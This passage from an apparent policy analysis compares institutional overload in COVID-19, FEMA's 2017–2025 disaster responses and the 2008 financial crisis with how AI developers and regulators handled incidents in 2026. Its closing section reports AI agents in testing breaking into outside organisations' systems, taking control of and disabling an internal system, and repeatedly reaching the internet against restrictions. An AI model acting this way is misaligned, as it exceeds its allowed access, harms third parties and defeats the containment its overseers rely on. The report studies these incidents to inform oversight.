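The overload hypothesis depends on whether one emergency harms unrelated work, and the hospital evidence on this is mixed. *Outcomes Among Patients Hospitalized With Non–COVID-19 Conditions* covers Alberta and Ontario. In Ontario, the average load on hospitals was 50 times as high in the busiest month as in the quietest. The study found that when hospitals were busier, COVID-19 patients were more likely to die within 30 days, but patients with five other conditions were not.

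American surgical patients fared differently in the first wave. According to *Association Between the COVID-19 Pandemic and Insurance-Based Disparities in Mortality*, the odds of death after urgent operations rose by 59 percent more in hospitals with very heavy COVID-19 burdens than in those with light ones. The gap was 40 percent for emergency operations, and there was no clear difference for elective ones, so the harm fell on patients whose operations could not wait. The Canadian results may differ because they cover a much longer period, and hospitals there may have learned to protect other patients after the first wave.

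Both results leave out patients who never came to the hospital. French and colleagues note that between March and May 2020, visits to US emergency departments fell by 23 percent for heart attacks and 20 percent for strokes. Many hospitals also suspended preventive and elective procedures, and some patients' conditions became serious as a result. A safety evaluation of an AI model is more like an elective procedure than emergency care, so we can learn little from the quality of the emergency response about the harm that delaying an evaluation would do.

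### The spreadsheet error

Contact tracers ask infected people whom they have met, then tell those contacts to isolate. In September 2020 England's public health agency sent laboratory results to its tracers in an old Excel file format that holds only 65,536 rows. As infections rose, the files filled up and left out any further cases. Between 25 September and 2 October, the records of nearly 16,000 infected people, up to a fifth of new cases, did not reach the tracers on time. The patients still received their results, but tens of thousands of their contacts were not warned promptly.

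The limit affected some areas much more than others, apparently by chance. In *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, Fetzer and Graeber (2020) compared 315 districts of England before and after the error. They estimate that the error led to between 126,836 and 185,188 additional infections and between 1,521 and 2,049 additional deaths. The published version, *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing* (2021), associates proper tracing with 63 percent fewer new infections and 66 percent fewer deaths over six weeks, relative to the cases tracers initially missed.

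Even the lower figures imply eight extra infections for every missed case and about one death for every ten missed cases. Fetzer and Graeber advise against taking the size of these estimates at face value, because infections spread between districts and grow non-linearly. But they show that the districts most affected by the error had not had faster-growing epidemics beforehand, which makes it less likely that the error hit places already in trouble by coincidence.

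*Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event* (Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues, 2023) followed the people involved and reached a different result. It compared 15,285 of the delayed cases with 43,742 others from the same days. Tracers finished with the delayed cases an average of six days after the test, compared with three days for the others. Among people outside the household who had met the cases' infected contacts, 7.9 percent became infected in the delayed group and 5.9 percent in the other. But the two groups did not clearly differ in overall infections, hospital admissions or deaths. The systematic review *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing to Reduce Transmission of Infectious Diseases* interprets one of the figures as a slight rise in hospital admissions among the cases' direct contacts.

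The extra infections that Findlater and colleagues found outside households come to about 90, counting both rounds of contacts and ignoring the lower rates inside households. If each had grown into 20 infections over the following weeks, the total would be 1,800, about 1 percent of Fetzer and Graeber's estimates. For Fetzer and Graeber's estimates to be right, most of the extra spread must have passed through people whom no patient named, such as strangers in a pub. That is possible, and the tracing records would miss it. The delay probably did some harm, but how much is unsettled.

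Findlater and colleagues suggest that large-scale tracing may have had little effect at the time, because it was slow for everyone and most people were already limiting their contacts. An official report from September 2020, quoted by Fetzer and Graeber, had judged its effect on transmission "marginal" because few people cooperated fully. The programme had a budget of about £12 billion and had begun with 25,000 tracers. Losing capacity does harm only to the extent that the capacity was working, and this programme lacked cooperation more than staff or money.

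The error is still a literal case of saturation, though unusually, no backlog appeared. The tracers had no list of waiting cases, so they had no reason to think they were behind until someone discovered the error a week later. Once the missing records arrived, the tracers typically completed them within a day, as fast as the others. The bottleneck was a file that nobody had thought of as part of the response capacity, and hiring more people would not have removed it.

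### Preparing for another emergency

The first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), an independent investigation led by Baroness Heather Hallett, examined the country's preparations, including whether Brexit had interfered with them. In 2018 and 2019, officials were preparing for Britain to leave the European Union without an agreement, under the codename Operation Yellowhammer. The BBC's *Report could highlight the impact of Brexit on pandemic* describes documents showing that this work led the health department to slow, pause or stop almost 20 strands of pandemic planning, including one to prepare care homes for severe influenza. The Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, which brought together officials from across the government, did not meet for a year up to November 2019.

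Urgent planning for a no-deal Brexit took staff from the slower work of preparing for a pandemic, which is close to what the overload hypothesis predicts. Nicola Sturgeon, Scotland's first minister at the time, told the inquiry that she was unhappy about diverting time and energy in this way. The no-deal exit never happened, since Britain left with an agreement in January 2020.

There is also evidence that the Brexit planning helped. Michael Gove, a former Cabinet minister, told the inquiry that it had increased staffing. The inquiry's own lawyer, Hugo Keith, raised the possibility that it had left officials better trained and prepared for COVID-19, as The Independent's *No-deal Brexit ‘crowded out’ UK’s preparations for pandemic, Covid inquiry hears* reports. Both effects could be real. People who had practised emergency planning could organise quickly in 2020, but they still lacked the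 care home plan that colleagues had set aside.

Brexit also can't explain all of the delay. The programme to carry out the recommendations of Exercise Cygnus, a 2016 rehearsal for a flu pandemic, was already two years behind schedule by 2019, according to The Week's *Brexit, Matt Hancock and black swans*. Hallett concluded that the country had prepared "for the wrong pandemic" because officials concentrated on influenza. Zawya's *Brexit preparations hit UK's pandemic planning* adds that she criticised the "labyrinthine" complexity of emergency bodies and groupthink among advisers. Finishing the paused work would have helped care homes but would not have corrected a plan designed for influenza.

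### The lost month

In her statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, which covers decisions at the top of government, Hallett called February 2020 "a lost month". Scientists already knew the virus had spread beyond China and was causing more severe illness than China had reported. All four UK governments failed to see how serious and urgent the threat was, partly because they relied on misleading assurances that the country was prepared.

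According to The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report*, the Cabinet did not meet during the half-term break in February 2020, and the prime minister, Boris Johnson, did not chair any meeting of Cobra, the government's emergency committee, that month. Leaders overwhelmed by work would be unlikely to leave such gaps. Judged by what the same people would have done in a quiet week, they failed to recognise the danger rather than being too overloaded to respond.

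Earlier overload may still have contributed to the complacency of 2020. If officials had not paused pandemic planning when staff were diverted in 2019, they might have discovered how unprepared the country was, and ministers would have had less reason to feel reassured. But groupthink could have led even a fully staffed planning team to give the same assurances.

The harm from delay grew quickly in March. If infections double every three and a half days, waiting a week quadruples them. The UK government announced a lockdown on 23 March. According to modelling in the inquiry's report, acting a week earlier would have halved deaths in the first wave. *Covid Inquiry* (Dunton, 2025) puts the number of lives this would have saved at more than 20,000. Halving deaths is a smaller effect than the doubling calculation gives, probably in part because people had already begun to stay at home. The BBC's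 *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reports that the inquiry also thought voluntary measures before 16 March might have made a lockdown unnecessary.

By then officials were under what Hallett's report calls extreme pressure, and they had started with little data. But she attributed much of the trouble to the slow start. The delay had created the overload, because a government that acts in February has more options and fewer patients than one that acts in late March.

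An inquiry that knows how events turned out may judge decisions too harshly, although Hallett recognised this and tried to assess them in context. Ministers in Edinburgh, Cardiff and Belfast had different workloads from those in London, but they relied too much on the UK government to lead, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025). Four governments making the same mistake is therefore weaker evidence than four independent mistakes would be.

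### Fatigue and recovery

Bales cites work on disaster fatigue by Ingham and colleagues, who studied communities. Hospital records provide a partial test of whether professionals also cope less well with each new wave.

In Kadri and colleagues' data, crowding raised the risk of death more between June and August 2020 than between March and May, even though doctors by then used steroids more often and ventilators more selectively. Tired staff could explain this, but so could the better treatment itself, because once an effective drug exists, crowding can cause deaths by keeping patients from getting it.

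Later evidence suggests that hospitals recovered between waves. In the study of more than 7,000 patients, the risk of death rose in the winter surge of 2020–21 and returned to its earlier level in the spring. About one in five deaths were attributable to strain in late 2021, compared with nearly one in four in 2020. If fatigue had built up from wave to wave, that share should have risen, although the two estimates come from studies of different hospitals and have wide uncertainty ranges. Hospitals had still not learned to avoid the problem, and strain was causing thousands of deaths eighteen months into the pandemic.

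Deaths only partly measure how much a crisis exhausts a health system. Nurses may keep patients alive through a surge and then resign, and the loss of staff would show only in the next emergency. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2026) concluded that Britain's healthcare systems had "coped, but only just", which is consistent with their having met demand by using up their reserves.

### Good decisions under pressure

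Some institutions made good decisions in the same months. In March 2020, researchers at the University of Oxford started RECOVERY, a trial that randomly assigned patients in British hospitals to usual care, with or without a candidate treatment, and compared deaths within 28 days. By June they had found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut the death rate among patients on ventilators from 41 to 29 percent. They also found that hydroxychloroquine, which many doctors were prescribing, did not help.

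The RECOVERY trial succeeded in severely strained hospitals partly because the researchers asked little of bedside staff. Staff filled in short forms, and much of the follow-up data came from existing health records. The trial shows that an overloaded system can still produce good evidence if the extra work is small.

But hospital overload could undo the drug's benefits. Applying Kadri's doubled odds to a ventilated patient on dexamethasone would raise the risk of death from 29 percent to about 45 percent, higher than the risk for untreated patients in the trial. This calculation is rough, because the doubling is an average across all COVID-19 patients and applies only to the busiest 1 percent of hospital-months. But it suggests why Kadri and colleagues thought surges had reduced the gains from new treatments.

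Drug regulators also moved quickly. Britain's regulator authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 2 December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. It used a rolling review, in which staff assess each batch of data as it arrives instead of waiting for the complete file. Unlike the hurried approvals that Carpenter described at the FDA, this shortens the wait by starting the review earlier, without reducing the hours that reviewers spend on the evidence. Other applications must have waited longer, though, unless the regulator added staff.

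Emergency income support was another success, though a messier one. On 20 March 2020 the British government promised to pay 80 percent of the wages of employees whom firms kept on without work, up to £2,500 a month. Applications opened a month later through the existing payroll tax system, and at its peak the scheme covered nearly nine million jobs. It paid some false claims and left out some people who had recently changed jobs. Ministers accepted these errors because checking every claim would have delayed payments.

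All three efforts relied on systems that existed before the crisis. The Oxford researchers used a network of hospital research staff, the regulator could already legally authorise medicines temporarily in an emergency, and the tax authority already knew what people earned. Each effort also had a question with a measurable answer: whether fewer patients died, whether the vaccine prevented illness, or how much a worker had been paid. Money was plentiful, and the people doing the work could make most detailed decisions without asking a minister. Prepared protocols mattered less for income support because the wage scheme was largely new.

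Contact tracing in England had money and staff too, but it depended on millions of people answering the phone and staying at home. This suggests that money is not enough when success depends on public cooperation. The comparison is informal, because the other examples are famous for having succeeded. Many other drug trials that began in 2020 were too small to answer their questions, although their organisers faced the same virus and the same pressure. RECOVERY differed from those trials more in its design than in the load it faced.

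### From a virus to AI

The pandemic was a single crisis. It closed schools, emptied airports and filled hospitals, but after March 2020 few people doubted that it was the most urgent emergency, so leaders could drop other business and borrow staff from quieter departments. They would have no such agreement about priorities if an AI break-in, a bank failure and a wave of layoffs happened at once. COVID-19 is therefore better evidence of how a heavy workload affects institutions than of how overlapping crises do. The Brexit planning and the surgical deaths are the most relevant parts of this history, because in both cases an unrelated demand competed for the same people.

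The severity of the pandemic was also easy to measure. Japan used the share of hospital beds in use in each prefecture as a key signal for measures such as a state of emergency, according to *COVID-19-specific Prefectural Hospital Bed Utilization Rate and In-hospital Mortality Among COVID-19 Patients*. Frontier AI has no comparable measure of danger, as Anthropic's two answers about the same threshold showed. If British ministers lost a month in responding to a known kind of disease that doctors could test for, officials might lose longer when the size of the danger is in dispute.

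The lesson of RECOVERY applies to only part of AI safety. Researchers can prepare trials in advance to check whether a training method reduces a known failure, as Chen and colleagues did with their ten trials. But they have no measure as simple as RECOVERY's 28-day death count for whether an AI system is hiding its objectives. Judging that relies on a few experienced people, and the French hospitals' experience is a warning about moving newcomers into such work during an emergency.

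English ministers also had the legal authority they needed to respond to the pandemic. They imposed the first lockdown under a 1984 public health law, so they did not have to wait for Parliament to give them the power. American officials have no comparable law for stopping an AI training run.

Official learning was slow even though the hazard was visible and public demand for answers was strong. The inquiry published its first report in July 2024, more than four years after the first lockdown. The UK Government (2026) responded in March 2026 to the report on top-level decisions, and further reports will follow until 2027. Hospitals, which saw the results of their decisions within weeks, learned much sooner, as the fall in death rates during 2020 shows. An AI regulator that waited for a similar inquiry would receive advice about models that developers had already replaced several times.

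## Case histories: overlapping hurricanes and the financial crisis of 2008

The pandemic was a single emergency that leaders agreed to put first, but in 2017 and 2008 American officials had to deal with several emergencies at once. In 2017 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which leads the federal response to disasters, had the legal power to help but too few trained people. In September 2008 financial officials had experienced staff, but they lacked some of the powers they wanted and often had only a weekend to decide.

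### FEMA in the autumn of 2017

Hurricane Harvey struck Texas on 25 August 2017. Hurricane Irma reached the Caribbean on 6 September and then Florida, Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico on 20 September, and wildfires spread through northern California in October. In its own review, FEMA (2018) counted 692 earlier disasters for which it was still providing aid when Harvey arrived. It had written its plans for one incident at a time.

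FEMA was short of staff before the first storm. Its long-term target was 16,305 people for work at disaster sites. At the end of September 2017, after all three hurricanes had struck, it had 11,656, about 71 percent of the target. FEMA divides its field staff into 23 groups by type of work, such as logistics or helping survivors claim aid. When Maria struck, 18 of the 23 groups had a quarter or less of their staff available, according to *FEMA Disaster Workforce* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

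Available staff turned down 30 percent of requests to deploy for Harvey, 43 percent for Irma and 48 percent for Maria. If the Maria rate applied evenly, a group with 25 of every 100 people available could send only 13. FEMA officials blamed fatigue from the earlier storms and the harsh conditions in Puerto Rico. The rate fell to 18 percent for a second set of California fires in December. Any fatigue may have passed within three months, or staff may have preferred working in California to working in Puerto Rico without electricity.

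FEMA therefore sent people into jobs they had not trained for. At the peak of the response in October, 54 percent of its staff were working in roles for which they did not hold the agency's "Qualified" title, according to GAO's *2017 Hurricanes and Wildfires* (2018). The title was a poor measure of skill, so FEMA may have had more or fewer competent people than its records showed. In all 14 focus groups that GAO asked about the title, staff described "Qualified" colleagues who couldn't do their jobs, and in ten they described capable colleagues without the title. One supervisor admitted approving tasks that he knew a trainee could not perform well.

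FEMA also found extra staff quickly. It borrowed 2,740 volunteers from other parts of its parent department, the Department of Homeland Security, and another 1,323 from the rest of the federal government, which the scheme had not covered before. Between August and November it hired 4,095 local people. An agency can add staff on this scale when much of the work, such as handing out supplies, takes little training.

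### Why Puerto Rico fared worse

The response went better in Texas, Florida and California than in Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. GAO attributes this partly to preparation. FEMA had run exercises with the three states, knew their officials from earlier disasters and had moved people and supplies into place before the hurricanes arrived. In the two territories, the storms disabled the local governments, and FEMA had to do work that a state would normally do. It took nearly a year to restore electricity to every home in Puerto Rico, according to CNN (2018).

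The overlap between disasters contributed to the delay. Maria came last, so FEMA had to pull staff from other disasters. FRONTLINE's *FEMA Report Acknowledges Failures in Puerto Rico Disaster Response* describes how FEMA's warehouse in Puerto Rico was almost empty because most of its supplies had gone to the Virgin Islands after Irma. FEMA's plans had assumed that at least one supply base in the two territories would survive a major hurricane and could serve both. After Irma and Maria, neither territory's base could operate normally.

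But Puerto Rico would have been hard to help even if no other disaster had struck that year. It is an island more than a thousand miles from the mainland, with a neglected power grid and a government that was $74 billion in debt and so had almost no policy space. The territory's plan that FEMA consulted was for earthquakes and tsunamis, a mistake much like Britain's preparation for the wrong pandemic. By contrast, FEMA's plan for Florida projected that 31.3 percent of residents would lose power, and 31.8 percent did. GAO does not estimate how much of the delay came from overlap and how much from distance, poverty or bad planning.

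California shows the effect of overlap more clearly, because it was well prepared and easy to reach. FEMA was slow to send staff to the October fires there because most of its workforce was already working on the hurricanes, according to Claims Journal's *FEMA Slammed for Puerto Rico Hurricane Response by Government Watchdog* (2018). A storm in the Caribbean could therefore delay help for an unrelated fire 3,000 miles away. The state coped because it had its own emergency managers and firefighters. Overlap did the most damage where the local government could not make up for missing federal help.

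### The hurricanes of 2024 and the Los Angeles fires

Hurricanes Helene and Milton struck the southeastern United States less than two weeks apart in September and October 2024. FEMA sent out 13,500 employees, the most in its history. GAO's *Disaster Assistance High-Risk Series*, published in September 2025, gives the share of field staff who were available to deploy elsewhere.

| Month | Disasters with FEMA staff in the field | Field staff free |
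|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 73 | 35% |
| June 2024 | 82 | 17% |
| November 2024 | 127 | 4% |
| January 2025 | 115 | 17% |
| August 2025 | 71 | 16% |

In early November, the group that helps survivors apply for aid had nine of its 2,585 people free, and the logistics group had 13 of 1,637. If another hurricane had hit that week, the two groups would have had almost no one to send.

The first and last rows have nearly the same number of disasters, but less than half as many staff were free in August 2025. A smaller workforce could explain this, as could larger disasters that each needed more staff. The number of open disasters was also growing because recoveries last so long, which keeps the load high even in a calm year. In 2025, FEMA was still spending money on Hurricane Sandy, which struck in 2012.

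After Helene, FEMA again used people without the right training, including staff who normally manage grants. They struggled to help survivors with their applications and passed many of the applications to experienced colleagues, adding to the workload they were meant to reduce. By December 2024 FEMA had a backlog of about 500,000 such applications.

Responding quickly has strained other agencies too. After the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025, the White House gave the Environmental Protection Agency 30 days to clear hazardous household materials, a job that agency officials said would normally take two to four months. The agency finished on time, but its staff were burned out, and many reached the legal limit on overtime pay only a few months into the year. The people it sends to disasters normally respond to oil and chemical spills, and that work falls behind whenever they are away.

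An agency's attempt to clear old work can also leave it short-staffed for the next emergency. In early 2025 FEMA halved the extra staff in its call centres to concentrate on claims from 2024. When floods killed more than 130 people in Texas that July, survivors faced long waits and unanswered calls.

### Staff cuts without a plan

After 2017 FEMA tried to build lasting capacity by raising its target for field staff to 17,670 by 2025 and opening an office to manage the hiring. At the start of fiscal 2022 the agency was still about 35 percent short of staff across its positions, and it blamed burnout partly on the year-round pace since COVID-19. As hiring began to help, the number of groups with less than 70 percent of their positions filled fell from 13 of the 23 in October 2023 to nine in November 2024.

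The Trump administration reversed this. According to GAO's *FEMA Workforce* (2026), 4,321 people, about 17 percent of the workforce, left in fiscal 2025, 55 percent more than the year before. FEMA hired 2,907 people in the same year, so the net loss was much smaller. By April 2026 it had 20,968 employees, 19 percent fewer than in January 2025 and 11 percent fewer than in June 2024. The June 2024 comparison is probably fairer, because in January 2025 the agency still had extra staff for its hurricane response.

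FEMA's loss of experienced staff may matter more than the drop in its total staff. It had about 100 senior executives, and 58 left between January 2025 and January 2026, compared with fewer than 13 in a typical year. FEMA also used about 1,290 volunteers from other agencies for Helene and Milton but expected to have only 240 for the 2026 hurricane season, because the agencies that lend them, such as the federal cybersecurity agency, had been cutting their own staff.

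In August 2026 GAO concluded that FEMA had made these cuts without working out how many people it needed. FEMA had withdrawn its strategic plan in May 2025 and suspended its staffing targets. Court filings show that its offices recommended keeping about 23,000 staff, but the plan it sent to the Department of Homeland Security in December 2025 proposed 11,383. FEMA said it was waiting for guidance from a review council that President Trump had appointed, and officials told GAO that without that guidance they were "wandering around in the dark". In May 2026 the council advised shifting much of the responsibility for disasters to state and local governments, according to NOTUS's *FEMA Cut Staff Without Planning for Future Work, Watchdog Says* (2026).

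An administration that wants states to do more has a reason to shrink FEMA, and some cuts might be justified. But GAO objected that nobody had checked whether the remaining staff could meet duties that the law still imposes. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations but said that FEMA, which had not had a Senate-confirmed administrator since January 2025, would not start a new strategic plan or a staffing analysis until it had one.

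FEMA's staff shortage in 2026, like the vacant seats on the Second Circuit, is therefore largely the result of political decisions. The shortage would overload the agency only when storms came. GAO's report appeared before the usual peak of the hurricane season, so it is evidence of a weaker agency but not of a failed response.

### September 2008, day by day

Money and Banking's *Financial Crisis* (2018) dates the start of the crisis to 9 August 2007, when the French bank BNP Paribas stopped investors from withdrawing money from three funds that held American mortgage debt. In September 2008, more than a year later, the most important decisions fell to three people: Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary; Ben Bernanke, chairman of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank, or Fed); and Timothy Geithner, president of the Fed's New York branch.

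| Date | What happened | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday 7 September | The government takes control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which own or guarantee nearly half of American mortgages | A law from July 2008 |
| Friday 12 to Sunday 14 | Officials look for a buyer for the investment bank Lehman Brothers and fail | None needed for a private sale |
| Monday 15 | Lehman files for bankruptcy at 1:45 am | Bankruptcy law |
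| Tuesday 16 | The Fed agrees to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG; a large money-market fund admits it can't repay savers in full | The Fed's emergency lending power |
| Thursday 18 | Paulson and Bernanke ask leaders of Congress for new powers | None yet |
| Friday 19 | The Treasury guarantees money-market funds | A 1934 fund for stabilising the dollar |
| Sunday 21 | The Fed lets the investment banks Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley become bank holding companies | Existing banking law |
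| Monday 29 | The House of Representatives rejects a $700 billion rescue by 228 votes to 205 | – |
| Friday 3 October | The House passes a revised version and President Bush signs it | A new law |

Officials made three of these decisions over weekends because markets were closed. Once trading resumed on Monday, a firm without cash would default on its first payments. Lehman's lenders withdrew in the week of 8 September, and on Friday evening the government called the heads of the main Wall Street firms to a meeting. *Excerpts from Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010) covers the meeting in detail. The British bank Barclays nearly bought Lehman, but the deal collapsed on Sunday over problems involving British regulators. Extra staff in Washington could not have changed a British decision or given officials more time before Monday.

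The crises were also linked. Money-market funds lend for short periods and promise savers that a dollar invested will always be worth a dollar. The Reserve Primary Fund had lent to Lehman, and its losses on those loans cut its shares to 97 cents. Savers then withdrew about $300 billion from similar funds within days. This is the kind of domino effect that Lawrence and colleagues describe, and it left the same three officials with a new emergency before they had finished dealing with AIG.

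Officials could use existing legal powers within days, but new powers took longer. Paulson had asked for authority over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac on 13 July, and Bush signed the law 17 days later, more than five weeks before officials needed it. Congress passed the $700 billion rescue 15 days after the meeting on 18 September. The Treasury put its first money into banks on 28 October, nearly six weeks after that meeting.

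The main cause of that delay was that many members of Congress opposed using public money to save banks just before an election. A shortage of staff does not explain it, since Treasury officials had drafted a plan for rescuing the banks in April 2008 but expected Congress to refuse such powers until a crisis was plain to see. Overload in Congress is also an unlikely cause, since members passed a bill to fund the government and the annual defence bill in the same two weeks. Fifteen days is fast for a law of that size, and the fear that followed Lehman's collapse probably helped it pass, but the Treasury got its new powers only after the damage had begun.

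### Did the law prevent a rescue of Lehman?

Lehman's collapse is the best-known case in which officials say they lacked the authority to act. The Fed can lend to firms other than banks in emergencies, but the borrower must offer collateral that satisfies the Fed. Bernanke has said repeatedly that Lehman did not have enough, and that saving it would have meant breaking the law.

Ball (2016), in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, disputes this. Laurence Ball, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, allowed for Lehman's overvalued property and estimated that it had assets of about $570 billion and debts of about the same amount. But $115 billion of the debt was not due for at least a year. Even if every other lender had demanded repayment at once, Lehman would have needed

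$570 billion − $115 billion = $455 billion,

and it could have pledged assets worth $570 billion. Those assets would have had to lose a fifth of their value before they failed to cover the loan. Ball's more realistic estimate is that Lehman needed about $88 billion to stay open for weeks or months, and it had at least $131 billion of assets that an existing Fed lending programme accepted.

The record of the discussions also favours Ball. The Fed's staff had studied Lehman's cash problems and ways to help it since the spring. Ball found little discussion of Lehman's collateral before the bankruptcy and none of the legal limits on lending. Eight days after the bankruptcy, Bernanke told Congress that the Fed and the Treasury had declined to commit public money because investors had had time to prepare. He didn't mention the law. Fed officials reply that Lehman was insolvent and a loan would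 have been too risky. They had a few days to judge this in a falling market and Ball had years to study the accounts, but he points out that they never produced an analysis of Lehman's balance sheet to support their claim.

Ball argues that officials let Lehman fail because they feared a political backlash and underestimated the harm the bankruptcy would do. He also concludes that Paulson made the decision, although the law gave it to the Fed alone. If he is right, the Fed had the authority to rescue Lehman, but officials lacked the will and judgement to use it.

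Overload doesn't explain the refusal to rescue Lehman well either. The Fed's rescue of Bear Stearns in March, when no other large firm was close to collapse, might suggest that officials decided better with one emergency at a time, but they also rescued AIG two days after refusing Lehman, in an even more crowded week. The difference was that they had seen how markets reacted to Lehman's failure. A tired official may still have misjudged the danger on the Sunday, but Ball's evidence can't separate tiredness from an ordinary mistake.

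### What more staff would have changed

A thousand more trained people in September 2017 would have let FEMA send help to California sooner and rely less on staff without the right skills. The Treasury in September 2008 lacked the legal authority to buy shares in banks, and hiring more economists would not have changed that. More lawyers might have found a few more forgotten powers, as happened with the 1934 currency fund, but only Congress could grant new ones.

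The two kinds of limit can also combine. The environmental agency's clean-up teams ran into a legal cap on overtime, so changing the law would have given the agency more working hours without hiring anyone. Puerto Rico needed staff, but also a working port, a power grid and a government with money. An office can find out which limit it faces by asking what would happen if its staff doubled. At an AI company with a long queue of unread safety flags, the queue would shrink. A federal office that lacks the power to stop a training run would understand the danger better but still could not stop it.

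### Whether the financial reforms lasted

In response to the crisis, Congress gave financial officials new powers and took away some they had used. The October 2008 law barred the Treasury from using the currency fund to guarantee money-market funds again. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created a procedure for winding down a large failing financial firm, which officials had lacked when Lehman failed. But it stopped the Fed from making emergency loans to a single firm, as it had done with AIG. The Fed must now open such lending to many firms and get the Treasury secretary's approval.

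Officials still responded quickly to later crises after the reforms. When savers fled money-market funds in March 2020, the Fed set up a lending programme to support the funds within days, and Congress temporarily lifted its ban on Treasury guarantees. In March 2023 regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on a Friday. By Sunday evening they had promised to protect all its depositors, and the Fed had opened a new source of loans to banks across the country. The officials of 2023 had more than a decade of experience with these powers, and the problem was smaller than in 2008, so their speed doesn't prove that the new laws worked better.

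Legal powers have lasted longer than FEMA's staffing gains. Repealing a law takes a vote in Congress, while FEMA suspended its staffing targets without one. But laws don't always protect staff. In 2006, after the failures that followed Hurricane Katrina, Congress barred the Department of Homeland Security from substantially reducing FEMA's capabilities. That ban was in force throughout the cuts of 2025 and 2026, and unions, nonprofits and local governments sued in January 2026 to enforce it.

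## Observation: AI developers and regulators during the incidents of 2026

The incidents of 2026 were real emergencies at frontier AI companies, whereas hurricanes and bank failures are only analogies. During testing, several developers' AI agents broke into the computers of outside organisations, and governments had to decide how to respond while the companies were still finding out what had happened. Detailed accounts exist for only a few of these incidents, and the companies themselves wrote much of what is available.

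### How long the affected parties waited

The table gives two delays for each incident, one measured from the event and one from when the developer found out. The first includes time when the developer did not yet know about the event. The developer could have avoided the second by sending a message.

| Incident | When it happened | Developer aware | Affected party told | Days since event | Days since developer aware |
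|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models breached three organisations | From April | – | Public on 30 July | 91 to 120 | – |
| An OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 84 | At least 29 |
| OpenAI agents entered Hugging Face's systems | 11 July | 19 July | 20 July | 9 | 1 |
| OpenAI agents targeted US government websites | – | – | Public by 26 September | – | – |
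| Google models hacked outside organisations | – | – | Public by the end of September | – | – |

Dashes mark missing dates. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates for Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the breach of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, from government emails and text messages. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) gives the Anthropic dates, which end with the public announcement, so the three organisations may have learned of the breaches sooner.

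*OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites* (Moon, 2026) lists the Commerce Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Education as targets. The Indian Express names Google among the companies whose models hacked other organisations. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Meta and some independent model testers also had incidents.

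Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems before OpenAI did. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, then announced it without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI saw suspicious activity in its own network on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day. Almost all of the nine-day wait was therefore because OpenAI was slow to detect the problem, not because it was slow to report it.

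OpenAI did not know about the Medicare breach for up to 55 days. After its security team recorded the breach, at least 29 more days passed before the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI had wanted to give a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company would now notify affected parties immediately, "even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026).

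OpenAI's security staff were busy in those weeks, while the company finished its report on Hugging Face and searched the records of billions of past test and training runs. But a warning takes far less work than an investigation, and the email that OpenAI eventually sent was five paragraphs long. The company chose to wait for a full account, and it could just as easily have made that choice in a quiet month.

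### Nine days inside the Australian government

OpenAI's email arrived at 2:42 am on Thursday 10 September in an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day, and it attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. They found the email after almost 36 hours, began testing the claim on Monday, confirmed it on Tuesday and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the breach until Saturday 19 September.

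This doesn't look like overload. The agency had analysts working around the clock, and the minister responsible asked for an urgent meeting on the day her advisers heard. But the agency had classed the breach as "low" in impact, so its staff followed the usual routine for a minor software flaw, verifying and repairing it before telling others. When a minister's aide asked whether the AI Safety Institute knew, the agency's security chief replied that he would be happy to contact it the following week. The flaw in the statistics website was minor, but people outside the security team saw that the breach mattered because an AI agent had broken into a government system.

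Meanwhile, on 16 September, OpenAI had published a framework for reporting such incidents. According to news reports that the minister's aide passed on, the company would publish some cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Cases that affect a third party go on OpenAI's "Slow Track". Publishing these cases slowly makes sense, since details could help other attackers, but it is no reason to delay a private warning to the victim.

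The Medicare portal was breached about three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the breach became a crisis two months after that attack, because OpenAI found it only when searching its old records. OpenAI's disclosure about the American websites followed within days of Australia's announcement. Such a search can bunch crises together even if the incidents were spread out, and under the queueing formulas, bunched arrivals cause much longer delays than a steady flow.

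### The warnings before Hugging Face

OpenAI's report, which the company published on 26 August, shows that staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks.

- **Around 26 May:** an internal team observed agents reaching the internet when they should not have.
- **27 June:** a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff on call traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that there was no need to stop the test.
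- **4 and 5 July:** agents' activity crashed a shared internal system. Investigators found that agents had taken control of it and switched it off.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed cybersecurity tests after adding new restrictions.
- **8 July:** agents reached the internet again by another route.

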